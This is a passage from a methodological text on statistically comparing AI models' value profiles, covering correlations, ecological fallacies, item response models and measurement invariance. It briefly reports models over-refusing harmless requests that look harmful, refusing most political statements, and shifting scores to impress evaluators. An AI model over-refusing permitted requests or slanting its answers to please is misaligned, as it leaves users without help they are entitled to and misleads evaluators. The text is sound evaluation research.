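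If the profiles are rankings without ties, the concordance coefficient r_c adds nothing to Spearman's ρ. Two such rankings of the same 16 values always have the same mean and variance, which makes the two coefficients equal.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predict how people would judge 60 situations. They then compared the predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. One model gave only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages had 57 different values.

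A correlation between average profiles also ignores how much each model's answers vary. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national group. About 92 percent of the squared distance between models and human groups came from a shift in average values, and a correlation would miss any part of that shift that affected all values equally.

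### The uncertainty of a short profile

A correlation over 16 values is imprecise even if thousands of dilemmas lie behind it. The usual confidence interval relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

The sample size n is the number of values, not the number of dilemmas. For a Spearman correlation of 0.5 over 16 values, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.28. The 95 percent interval for z runs from about 0.01 to 1.09, which converts back to a correlation between roughly 0.0 and 0.8. Strictly, the interval should be slightly wider for a Spearman correlation. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would require more than 200 values. The correlations between stated and revealed rankings in the previous section also cover 16 values, so they are similarly imprecise.

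This interval treats the 16 values as a sample of all the values an evaluator might have listed. If the claim concerns only these 16, the evaluator should instead resample the dilemmas, recalculate both profiles and see how much the correlation varies. The resulting interval may be much narrower, but it doesn't apply to values outside the list.

### What averages leave open

Each score in a value profile usually summarises answers to many items, so a correlation between profiles is a correlation between averages. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that a correlation between group averages can be much stronger than the correlation across individuals. Across nine regions of the United States in 1930, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at 0.946, but across individuals,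 being Black and being illiterate correlated at only 0.203.

For immigrants, even the sign of the correlation with illiteracy differed between individuals and regions. Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than people born in the country (9.9 against 3.1 percent), so the correlation across individuals was 0.118. But regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619, probably because immigrants tended to settle where most other residents could read.

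Regional percentages can't show which people are illiterate. In New England, 76,000 of the 6.7 million residents aged ten or over were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The census counted 4,000 residents who were both, but any number from 0 to 76,000 would have been possible with the same totals. The regional percentages would not have changed, and neither would the ecological correlation (Robinson's term for a correlation between groups).

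Robinson's equation connects the two levels. Solved for the individual correlation r, it is

r = η_x η_y r_e + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_w

where r_e is the ecological correlation, r_w is the average correlation within groups, and η² is the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups. In a value test, the items take the place of people and the values take the place of regions. Suppose two models' profiles correlate at 0.95, but which value an item tests accounts for only 10 percent of the variance in each model's answers. If the answers are unrelated within each value, the correlation across items is 0.1 × 0.95, or just 0.095.

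Correlations between group averages (ecological correlations) tend to rise as the groups get larger. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across 48 states and 0.946 across nine regions. An evaluator who merges 16 values into four broad ones should therefore expect a higher correlation between models, even though no answer has changed.

### People within countries

Studies that compare language models with people often use national averages. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead compared ten models with each of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, who lived in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 53 survey items to each model 20 times and took its most frequent answer. A person's alignment with a model on one item was

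1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of points on the scale

They then averaged these scores over the 45 items that all ten models had answered.

Swedes had the highest average alignment and Bulgarians the lowest. The gap of 0.09 between them was wider than the gap between any two groups defined by education, income, religion or another of the 15 personal characteristics studied. Giving every country a similar mix of these characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries.

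Yet most of the variation was among people in the same country. Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance in individual alignment. Adding the personal characteristics raised the range to 27.8–42.8 percent, which left more than half of the variance unexplained for every model. A national average is therefore a poor guide to how well a model's answers match a particular resident's.

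The importance of country also depended on the items. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained a much smaller share on 21 items about basic personal values, such as being rich or helping others, than on the full set, which also included political topics such as climate change and gay rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the political questions may reflect a country's political climate and media.

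The overall level of alignment is harder to interpret than the differences between groups of people. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, some models' overall scores varied considerably, but the differences between groups stayed stable. Habitually choosing the middle of the scale can also raise a score. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, always answering 3 gives an average alignment of 0.76, while always answering 5 gives 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which Wightman and colleagues say tend to answer near the midpoint, had the highest overall alignment, at 0.745 and 0.708, so part of their lead may come from how they use the scale. A check with an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint showed that this habit can't explain the main differences between groups.

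### Predicting the average person

Some researchers give a language model a description of a person, such as demographic details and earlier survey answers, and ask it to predict that person's answers to other questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested such predictions on four public datasets. In one of them, the Megastudy, the average prediction for each item correlated with the average human answer at 0.774 over 133 items.

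The researchers then compared the models with a baseline that uses no information about the person. For each item, it predicts the average answer of the other participants. The last column below shows how much of the variation around the item averages the language model explained.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variation around item averages explained |
|---|---|---|---|
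| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.3% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a fine-tuned open model | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The baseline was more accurate every time, but it had the advantage of using human answers to the same items, and the language models never saw those answers. A model might therefore still be useful where nobody has surveyed people yet. But the comparison shows that an accuracy of about 75 is no evidence that the model has captured anything about the individual.

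Random variation in people's answers explains only part of the failure. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same items twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 percent of the variance around the item averages persisted. Most of this stable variance was specific to the question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58 percent.

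Ahn and colleagues also found that a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on others. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But its correlation with the human item averages fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before.

### Items that nearly everyone endorses

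The item averages that make these predictions look more accurate than they are also make models look more similar than they are. In the constructed example below, models E and F rate six values from 1 to 10.

| | Average of all models | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Honesty | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Fairness | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Tradition | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Status | 3 | 4 | 2 |
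| Wealth | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The ratings of models E and F correlate at 0.76, but the two models fall on opposite sides of the average across all models on every value. Subtracting each value's average from the ratings changes the correlation to −1. The average also predicts model F's ratings better than model E's ratings do, because it is off by one point on every value, while model E's ratings are off by two.

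The high correlation comes from the gap between the three values that most models endorse and the three that they don't. Within each group of three, the correlation is −0.14. Extreme items in a test of outcomes, such as nuclear war in Trhlik and colleagues' comparison of writing contexts, raise the correlation in the same way.

Psychologists also face this problem when they compare people's personalities. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* distinguishes a profile's normative component, the sample averages, from its distinctive component, the individual's deviations from those averages. A raw correlation mixes the two, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that two models are unusually alike, as they might be if a developer trained one on the other's answers.

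Subtracting the averages can distort the correlation if they come from too few models. With only two models, the deviations are equal and opposite, so they always correlate at −1. With three, the deviations correlate at about −0.5 even if the models' real peculiarities are unrelated. The averages should therefore come from many other models. For comparisons with people, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human averages from both the human answers and the predictions.

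An evaluator can also keep the raw correlation and compare it with the correlation expected by chance. *A comparison of mean partialing and dual hypothesis testing* recommends testing both whether the similarity differs from zero and whether it differs from the similarity expected by chance, given how the profile's elements are distributed. If randomly chosen pairs of models correlate at 0.75 on average, a correlation of 0.76 between models E and F doesn't suggest that they are unusually similar. The raw correlation still reflects that both models put honesty well above wealth, which subtracting the mean profile would hide.

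### What to report beside a correlation

Agreement on single items is the most useful addition to a correlation. Cohen's kappa, introduced in the opening section, corrects this agreement for chance, but it accounts only for how often each model picks each answer overall. Suppose that all models agree on 80 of 100 dilemmas, choosing the first action in 40 and the second in 40, and split evenly on each of the other 20. Two models picked at random will then agree on about 90 of the dilemmas. Kappa sets the expected agreement at 50 percent and comes to 0.8. If the evaluator instead uses the share of models that chose each action to calculate the expected agreement for each dilemma, the average is 90 percent and the corrected agreement is zero, because the two models are no more alike than any other pair.

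Ratings and win rates also need a measure of how large the differences are. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, introduced the usual one for medical instruments. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small meter. The two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.94. The mean difference between them was only 2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. The "limits of agreement", which are the mean difference plus or minus two standard deviations, ran from about −80 to 76 litres per minute, too wide for clinical use.

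Models E and F have a mean difference of zero because their disagreements cancel out, but their limits of agreement are about −4.4 and 4.4 on a ten-point scale. For the two models whose ratings run from 1 to 5 and from 6 to 10, the mean difference and both limits are five points. A constant difference like this may only reflect one model's habit of using higher numbers, in which case subtracting it makes the two models interchangeable. It may also mean that one model attaches more importance to every value, and we can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

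Bland and Altman warn that limits of agreement calculated from averages of repeated measurements are too narrow for single measurements. Suppose the differences between two models have a standard deviation of 0.8 points when each rating is an average of 20 repeats, and each model's single answers have a standard deviation of 1 point around its average. The differences between single answers then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the limits are twice as wide for a user who asks each model once.

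Finally, the report should list the items with the largest gaps. Some of these gaps will be due to chance, so the evaluator should ask the items again before drawing conclusions. The report should also list any items excluded from the comparison. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight items because at least one model never gave a valid answer, and most of those items concerned controversial topics or specific institutions. A correlation over the remaining items can't show how far the models differ on the most contested ones.

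### When averages are the right thing to compare

Robinson concluded that ecological correlations can't replace individual ones, but they can still be useful. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that relations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth. *Ecological Correlation*, a short online article, cites the psychologists Lubinski and Humphreys, who advised researchers to correlate averages when they want to predict how groups behave. Many questions about AI models are of this kind. For example, a developer may want to know whether models that favour privacy in one test also favour it in another, in which case the answer to any one dilemma matters little.

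Averaging helps because it removes noise. Suppose a general leaning towards privacy accounts for 5 percent of the variance between models' answers to a single item, and the other 95 percent is unrelated from one item to the next. Two such items correlate at only 0.05 across models. But the averages of two separate sets of 100 items correlate at

100 × 0.05 / (100 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.84

Both figures are correct. The higher one supports the claim that the two tests rank models similarly, but the lower one shows that a model's answer to one dilemma does not reliably predict its answer to another.

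Averaging across items removes only what varies from item to item, so a model's habit of choosing high numbers remains because it affects every item. Averaging also removes some real differences, since most of the stable differences between the people in Twin-2K-500 were specific to the question. A correlation across models also needs many models, preferably from different developers, because several versions of one model provide little more evidence than a single model.

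### Claims a correlation supports

If the correlation between two profiles is high and its interval is narrow, an evaluator can say that the models rank the tested values similarly. To say that the two are more alike than most models, the evaluator needs a correlation that remains after subtracting each value's average across models, or that clearly exceeds the correlations of other pairs.

A claim that one model is closer to people than another needs a direct test of the difference. If one model's profile correlates with a human average at 0.7 and another's at 0.5, the evaluator should resample the same items for both models and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the correlations. Even a clear difference would show only which model is closer to the average for that population.

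A correlation between two models' profiles, however high, does not justify the claim that the models would give the same answers. A developer who wants to replace one model with the other needs to know their agreement on single items and the limits of agreement, and to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Bland and Altman advise making that decision before collecting the data.

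## Fitting an item response model

The averages behind a value profile give every item the same weight. This wastes information if some items distinguish AI models much better than others, and it can mislead if two models refused to answer different items. Item response models instead predict each answer from the properties of the item and the respondent's position on an unobserved scale, called the latent trait. Test designers developed these models for exams, where the trait is an ability such as arithmetic, but in a value test it is a leaning, such as a tendency to put privacy first.

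### Difficulty and discrimination without correct answers

In the widely used two-parameter logistic model, a language model with trait θ answers an item as follows:

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Apart from the factor a, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the item in the opponent's place.

In an exam, an item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a candidate has an even chance of answering correctly. In a values questionnaire, which has no correct answers, b is the trait level at which a language model is as likely to agree as to disagree. A statement with a high b is therefore extreme, though it may be easy to judge. On a privacy scale, "Hospitals should not sell patient records" has a low difficulty because even models that lean weakly towards privacy agree with it. "A hospital must never share a record without consent, even to save a life" has a high difficulty because only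 models that lean strongly towards privacy are likely to agree.

The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of agreement rises around the item's difficulty. A language model whose trait level is one unit above the difficulty agrees 88 percent of the time if a is 2, but 62 percent if a is 0.5. An item with a discrimination of zero carries no information about the trait. If a is negative, agreement indicates a lower level of the trait, as with the reversed items in a personality inventory.

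Like an Elo scale, this scale has no natural zero, so a trait of zero does not mean that a language model is neutral. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a study of cultural knowledge, sets the average difficulty to zero. The direction of the scale is also arbitrary. *Semantic Scaling* (2024), which estimates political ideology from texts, notes that an ideology scale can be flipped without changing its predictions, so the evaluator has to decide which end means "privacy".

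### Equal totals, opposite estimates

Suppose a test has four statements, all with a difficulty of 0. The first two have a discrimination of 2 and the last two have a discrimination of 0.5. Model G agrees with only the first two and model H with only the last two, so both have a raw score of 2 out of 4.

The most probable trait for each model satisfies an equation that Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, derive for this kind of fit:

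Σ a × (y − P) = 0

Here y is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and P is the predicted chance of agreement. For model G the equation becomes

2 × 2 × (1 − P_strong) = 2 × 0.5 × P_weak

At θ = 0.86, P_strong is 0.85 and P_weak is 0.61, and both sides of the equation equal about 0.61. Model G's estimate is therefore +0.86, and by symmetry model H's is −0.86. If all four discriminations were equal, as in the simpler Rasch model, both estimates would be 0.

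The same weighting appears in real data. Takayama and Shimizu fitted an item response model to thousands of language models' answers to exam questions about government and politics. Models with similar average scores fell into separate bands with different ability estimates, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when the averages gave more weight to items with high discrimination. They point out that this merging follows from the equation above, so it isn't independent evidence that the model families are alike.

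Four items are far too few to tell models G and H apart. The standard error of a trait estimate is

1 / √(Σ a² × P × (1 − P))

The standard error is 0.93 for each model's trait estimate and 1.32 for the difference between them. The difference is 1.72, only 1.3 standard errors. With 40 items of the same kinds and the same pattern of answers, the standard error of each estimate would fall to 0.29, and the difference would be clear.

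The right weights also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. An item gets a low discrimination when its answers have little to do with the answers to the other items. Such an item is a poor measure of the shared leaning, but it may cover the one decision a hospital cares about.

### One trait, and nothing else in common

This kind of fit requires two assumptions, which *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) sets out for questionnaires. A single trait must account for the answers, and answers to different items must be independent once we know that trait. Answers to ten variants of one dilemma violate the second assumption. The AI model from the opening section violates the first, because it chose privacy in every hospital dilemma and care in every office dilemma. If we fit a single privacy trait, the model falls in the middle of the scale and looks undecided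 in both settings.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one trait is enough to describe language models' results on safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model to each of eight benchmarks, using up to 192 language models, and then looked for common factors among the eight resulting traits. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and three explained 77 percent. Language models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on answering harmless requests that merely look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A single "safety" score would have mixed these two traits, and a single "good values" score could likewise mix privacy and care.

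### Answers in more than two grades

Many value items offer degrees of agreement. The generalised partial credit model handles them by comparing neighbouring grades. If an answer is either grade k or grade k + 1, then

P(k + 1, given k or k + 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Four grades have three thresholds, β_1 to β_3. When the trait equals a threshold, the two grades on either side of it are equally likely. Multiplying the odds between successive grades, then scaling the results to sum to 1, gives the probability of every grade. With α = 1, thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 and a trait of 0, the four grades have probabilities of 13, 37, 37 and 13 percent. The thresholds may be unevenly spaced and differ between items, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger than the step from "disagree" to "agree". Averaging ratings from 1 to 4 gives every step the same size.

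### A two-stage test of political leaning

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied both formulas to political opinions. They argued that tests which force an answer onto a scale confuse whether a language model takes sides at all with which side it takes.

The study's 105 statements covered economic and social questions such as taxation, gun rights and immigration, and eight experts and peers reviewed them. The respondents were ChatGPT 3.5, the small Llama 3.2 1B, and two partisan versions of each, one fine-tuned on liberal texts and one on conservative texts. Each of the six models answered every statement 105 times in free text, giving 630 answers per statement and 66,150 in all. Another language model, Mistral Small, sorted the answers into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

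The refusal stage fits the two-parameter model to whether each reply took a position. The trait is a tendency to refuse, and an item's difficulty is the trait level at which an AI model refuses to take a position on the statement half the time. The leaning stage drops the refusals and fits a partial credit model to the remaining answers, with a separate trait that runs from left to right.

| | Base model refused | Liberal version refused | Conservative version refused |
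|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

In the leaning stage, both base models scored between their partisan versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies had claimed.

The paper misprints both formulas. It writes the logistic curve as e^x / (1 − e^x), where x is α(θ − β). That expression is undefined when the trait equals the difficulty and negative when the trait is higher, so it cannot be a probability. The denominator should be 1 + e^x, which gives the formulas above. The team fitted the data with mirt, a standard statistical package, so the misprint probably did not affect the results.

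The paper's account of the leaning stage also differs from the standard partial credit model. The paper describes the probability of the next grade among answers that reached "at least" the current one, whereas the standard model considers only answers in those two grades. In the example with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, the chance of the second grade is 73 percent among answers in the lowest two grades, but 37 percent among all answers that reached at least the first. "At least" belongs to the graded response model, in which one logistic curve gives the chance of an answer being in a certain grade or higher.

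Wachter and colleagues also infer a statement's political direction from the sign of its difficulty, whereas the standard model uses the sign of its discrimination. A conservative statement so mild that most liberals accept it has a low difficulty on a left-to-right scale, but agreeing with it is still evidence of a more right-wing position.

### Six models, not 630 respondents

Wachter and colleagues justify their 630 answers per statement with a rule that the sample should be at least five times the number of items, which makes the minimum 525 here. But the rule applies to independent respondents, and the test had only six. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), analysing single responses as though they came from separate participants is pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says that repeated answers may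 be independent draws from one model's distribution, but that counting them as participants makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how much information clustered answers contain:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of answers, m the number per respondent, and ρ the share of the variance between respondents. The refusal rates in the table imply that ρ is about 0.6 for refusals. The 630 answers to a statement therefore carry about as much information as answers from 630 / (1 + 104 × 0.6), or about ten, independent respondents.

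The repeats still show precisely how often each of the six models refuses or agrees, but they reveal little about how well a statement would separate other models, which is what a discrimination is meant to measure. Takayama and Shimizu likewise note that asking one language model repeatedly can reduce noise but adds no respondents.

The good fit that Wachter and colleagues report is also less impressive than it looks. The refusal stage has an R² of 0.864, but a ρ of 0.6 means knowing which of the six models replied would alone explain 60 percent of the variance.

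### A scale with partisans at both ends

Four of the six respondents had partisan training and also received a system prompt during the test that told them to reflect progressive or conservative values. Each statement's discrimination therefore mainly measures how well it separates deliberately liberal models from deliberately conservative ones. If both partisan versions accepted a statement, the fit would give it almost no weight, even if two ordinary chatbots disagreed about it.

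The partisan versions also define the midpoint. Suppose we could place the models on a fixed ruler, with the liberal version at −2, the conservative version at +2 and the base model at −0.5. The midpoint would be 0, so the base model would look slightly liberal. If weaker training had moved the conservative version only to +1, the midpoint would be −0.5 and the same base model would look balanced.

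Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is relative to these baselines, recommend a larger set of well-tested ones, and call the work a pilot study. Their result supports the claim that each base model's answers, when it gave any, fell between those of two partisan versions, but it does not show that the base models are politically neutral.

### The 7 percent that ChatGPT answered

ChatGPT took a position in only 7.45 percent of its replies, or about eight statements per run. Eight answers like those in the four-item example would give a score with a standard error of about 0.66, on a scale where most scores lie between −2 and 2. Averaging over many runs reduces this error.

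Repetition cannot correct the selection, however, because ChatGPT's leaning is estimated only from the statements it did not avoid. An item response model can handle missing answers if, at a given trait level, they would not differ from the observed ones. Refusals may well break this condition. For example, an AI model might agree with ten liberal and ten conservative statements if it had to answer them all. If it refuses the liberal ones as too controversial and answers the conservative ones, it will look conservative.

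As a safeguard, many analysts assume in advance that traits follow a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls uncertain scores towards zero. In the four-item example, a standard bell curve would shrink the estimates from ±0.86 to about ±0.5. A model that rarely answers can therefore appear moderate simply because there is little evidence about it. The maximum-likelihood scoring that Wachter and colleagues describe avoids this pull, but its scores are very unstable when a run contains few answers.

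Llama's leaning is better supported because it took a position on about 47 statements per run. For ChatGPT, the main finding is the refusal rate. It suggests that tests which forced older versions of ChatGPT to answer recorded many positions the model would rarely have volunteered, but it doesn't show what positions the model would take if pressed to answer.

### Treating abstention as an answer

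The nominal response model, which the statistician Darrell Bock proposed in 1972, needs no order among the answers. Takayama and Shimizu explain that it gives each category its own parameters. For category k,

P(k) = e^(s_k θ + c_k) / Σ e^(s_m θ + c_m)

where the sum covers all categories m. The slope s_k shows which end of the trait an answer goes with, and c_k how common it is.

An evaluator can include "it depends" as a category and let the data determine its slope. Suppose "privacy" has a slope of 1, "care" a slope of −1 and "it depends" a slope of 0, with intercepts of 0, 0 and 1. A language model with a trait of 0 then abstains 58 percent of the time, and one with a trait of 2 abstains 27 percent of the time. Abstention in this case indicates a weak leaning. If its slope were 0.8 instead, it would behave much like a choice for privacy, which might happen if refusing to discuss a record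 is itself a way of protecting it. (Davidson's model for ties fixes the slope of a tie exactly halfway between the two sides, so it cannot detect this.)

The nominal model with one trait uses that trait to explain both refusals and political leaning, a weakness the two-stage design avoids. If a developer trained an AI model to decline all political questions, its refusals come from that policy, not from a left or right leaning. The evaluator then needs one trait for refusing and another for leaning, and should estimate how strongly the two are related.

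### When both extremes disagree

The two-parameter and partial credit models assume that agreement either only rises or only falls as the trait increases. Moderate statements often violate this assumption. For example, an AI model that would never share a hospital record without consent disagrees with "A hospital may share a record without consent, but only to prevent serious harm", and so does one that would share it freely. A two-parameter fit may give this statement a discrimination near zero, as if the answers were random.

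Unfolding models assume that respondents agree with statements close to their own position. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) describes the generalized graded unfolding model as arguably the most popular of them for agreement scales. For a simple choice between agreeing and disagreeing, with d as the distance θ − δ between the respondent and the statement, it is

P(agree) = (e^(α(d − τ)) + e^(α(2d − τ))) / (1 + e^(3αd) + e^(α(d − τ)) + e^(α(2d − τ)))

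The parameter τ sets how far a model can be from a statement and still be likely to agree with it. With α = 1 and τ = −2, a model at the statement's position agrees 88 percent of the time. A model two units away in either direction agrees 53 percent of the time, and a model three units away agrees 28 percent of the time.

The same idea applies to choices between two options, where a respondent tends to pick the nearer one. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) fitted a model of this type to the votes of American legislators and Supreme Court justices. The model predicted most of the voting data better than standard scaling, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and its estimates matched the voters' public records more closely. This is good evidence that opposite extremes sometimes vote together. An evaluator can test whether language models at opposite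 extremes also give the same answers by plotting agreement with each moderate statement against the trait. A curve that rises and then falls calls for an unfolding model. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* argues that the shape of the popular unfolding model may be too rigid and proposes a more flexible one.

### Traits from forced choices

A Thurstonian item response model tries to recover the absolute levels that ipsative rankings hide. It assigns each statement a utility that depends on the trait behind it. Leaving out the scaling factor that Okada and colleagues use, the choice between a privacy statement and a care statement is

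P(privacy over care) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_p θ_p − a_c θ_c − κ)))

where κ allows for a general preference for one of the two statements.

The trait levels can be recovered when discriminations differ. Suppose the answers to one pair imply that 2θ_p − θ_c = 1, and those to another imply that θ_p − 2θ_c = −1. Together they give θ_p = 1 and θ_c = 1. If every pair had equal discriminations, the answers would determine only the difference between the traits, and levels of 1 and 1 would look the same as levels of 5 and 5. Pairs with one reversed statement help most because they provide information about the sum of the two traits, but value dilemmas rarely include a reversed statement.

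Forced choice also reduces how much a model can change its scores by trying to look good, as Okada and colleagues found. They gave nine language models 50 invented personas with known personality traits. Each model answered once honestly in character and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated 60 statements separately, trying to impress shifted the scores significantly for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the same statements appeared in 30 pairs of nearly equal desirability, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

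The pairs recovered the personas' true traits somewhat less well, though the correlation was still at least 0.5 for most models. Part of the loss may come from having half as many answers. The design is useful for value tests because a model trained to please can give the maximum rating to both privacy and care, since both sound admirable. But the 50 respondents were characters played by a model. Their scores show whether the test can detect differences between characters, and are weak evidence of how the nine models differ when they answer as themselves.

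### Flagging inconsistent respondents

A fitted model also predicts which combinations of answers are plausible. Person-fit statistics use this to find respondents whose score may be meaningless. The best known, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of a respondent's answers:

l = Σ (y × ln P + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P))

It then subtracts the value expected at that trait level and divides by the standard deviation.

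For example, two models could answer four privacy statements that each have a discrimination of 2, with difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. One model agrees with the two mild statements and rejects the two extreme ones, while the other does the reverse. Both get a trait estimate of 0, but the person-fit statistic l_z is about 0.7 for the first model and −6.5 for the second. A strongly negative value means the answers contradict the items' order of difficulty.

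Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use l_z to look for models that are unusually cautious on only some test items. They flag any run that scores below the 10th percentile of their reference models. By design, this threshold also flags about one in ten normal models, so a flag is a reason to read the model's answers but doesn't prove a fault.

If all items have the same difficulty and discrimination, every response pattern with the same total is equally probable, so l_z cannot distinguish a steady respondent from an erratic one. It also does not detect when a model becomes more cautious on every item, because that change shows up as a different trait score. A low l_z can come from erratic answers or from a coherent set of values that orders the statements differently than most other models do.

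### How many models and items

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in measuring a language model shrank with the square root of the number of items, and the error in measuring an item shrank with the square root of the number of models. A longer test therefore doesn't make the estimate of a single item's discrimination more precise, and halving the error in that estimate takes four times as many models.

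Small samples can also make the estimates unstable. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which examines this problem using 140 language models and 100 mathematics questions, describes two cases. An item's estimated difficulty grows towards infinity if almost every model gives the same answer, and its estimated discrimination does so if the item happens to split the models perfectly at some trait level. Value tests are prone to the first problem because nearly all models endorse statements such as "avoid needless harm".

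Even a large collection of models may be too small to estimate items' discrimination reliably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the second half on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. Priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. An evaluator should repeat this check before relying on any item's weight.

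Some providers reveal the probability that a language model assigns to each answer option. These probabilities are less noisy than a single picked answer, so they can partly make up for a shortage of models. In one of Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with picked answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with picked answers. But the two kinds of data are not interchangeable, because picked answers tended to give higher ability scores than probabilities did for the 22 models that had both.

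The numbers needed vary by test, but these results give a rough guide. With six models, an evaluator should report agreement and refusal rates and not try to estimate discriminations. With a few dozen, the Rasch model is safer because it estimates only one parameter per item. Estimating a separate discrimination for each item requires priors and roughly 100 to 200 models, preferably unrelated ones. About 40 items like those in the four-item example give a standard error near 0.3, and a test with weaker items needs more of them.

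### Claims a trait score supports

A trait score locates a language model relative to the models and items in the fit. If model G scores 0.9 and model H −0.9, each with a standard error of 0.3, an evaluator can say that G leans further towards privacy on this test. The evaluator can also use trait scores to predict single answers. For example, a model with a trait score of 1 should agree about 73 percent of the time with an item of difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. The best check on the whole fit is to compare such predictions with answers to items left out of the scoring.

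A score of 0 does not show that a model is neutral. Scores from two separate fits are comparable only if the fits share items or models that link their scales. If a model refused most items, its score describes its leaning only on the items it answered, so the refusal rate should appear beside the score.

With only a handful of models, conclusions apply only to those models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends treating such results as descriptive comparisons and generalising, if at all, to new items from a defined population. Even with hundreds of models, comparing G with H requires that each item have the same difficulty and discrimination for both. If one model family associates "patient records" with a legal duty and another with a technical database, models with the same trait level can give different answers.

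## Testing whether items measure the same thing in different models

Two model families may rate a statement about patient records differently because one values privacy more or because they understand the statement differently. Psychologists faced this problem when they translated questionnaires or gave them to different groups of people, and they developed tests for measurement invariance. A questionnaire has this property if its items relate to the trait it measures in the same way in every group.

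### Intercepts and loadings

The tests start from a simple equation for the answer to a rating item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait level is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, much like the discrimination in an item response model. The error covers everything else. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* to explain the psychologist William Meredith's 1993 definition of invariance. A test is invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers in every group. If a test is invariant across model families, knowing a model's family does not help us predict its answers once we know its trait level.

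Suppose models in families P and Q rate the statement "A hospital should ask before it shares a record" from 1 to 5. The item's loading is 0.8 in both families, but its intercept is 3.0 in P and 3.6 in Q. A model whose privacy trait level is 0.5 then answers 3.4 on average in P and 4.0 in Q. An evaluator who assumes equal intercepts will conclude that the Q model is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 units higher on privacy, although both models have the same trait level.

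Unequal loadings cause a different error. If the loading were 0.8 in P and 0.2 in Q, two models one unit apart would differ by 0.8 points in P but 0.2 in Q, so family Q's models would look more alike than they are.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers usually fit the equation to all items and groups at once, then add restrictions one at a time and check whether the fit gets worse.

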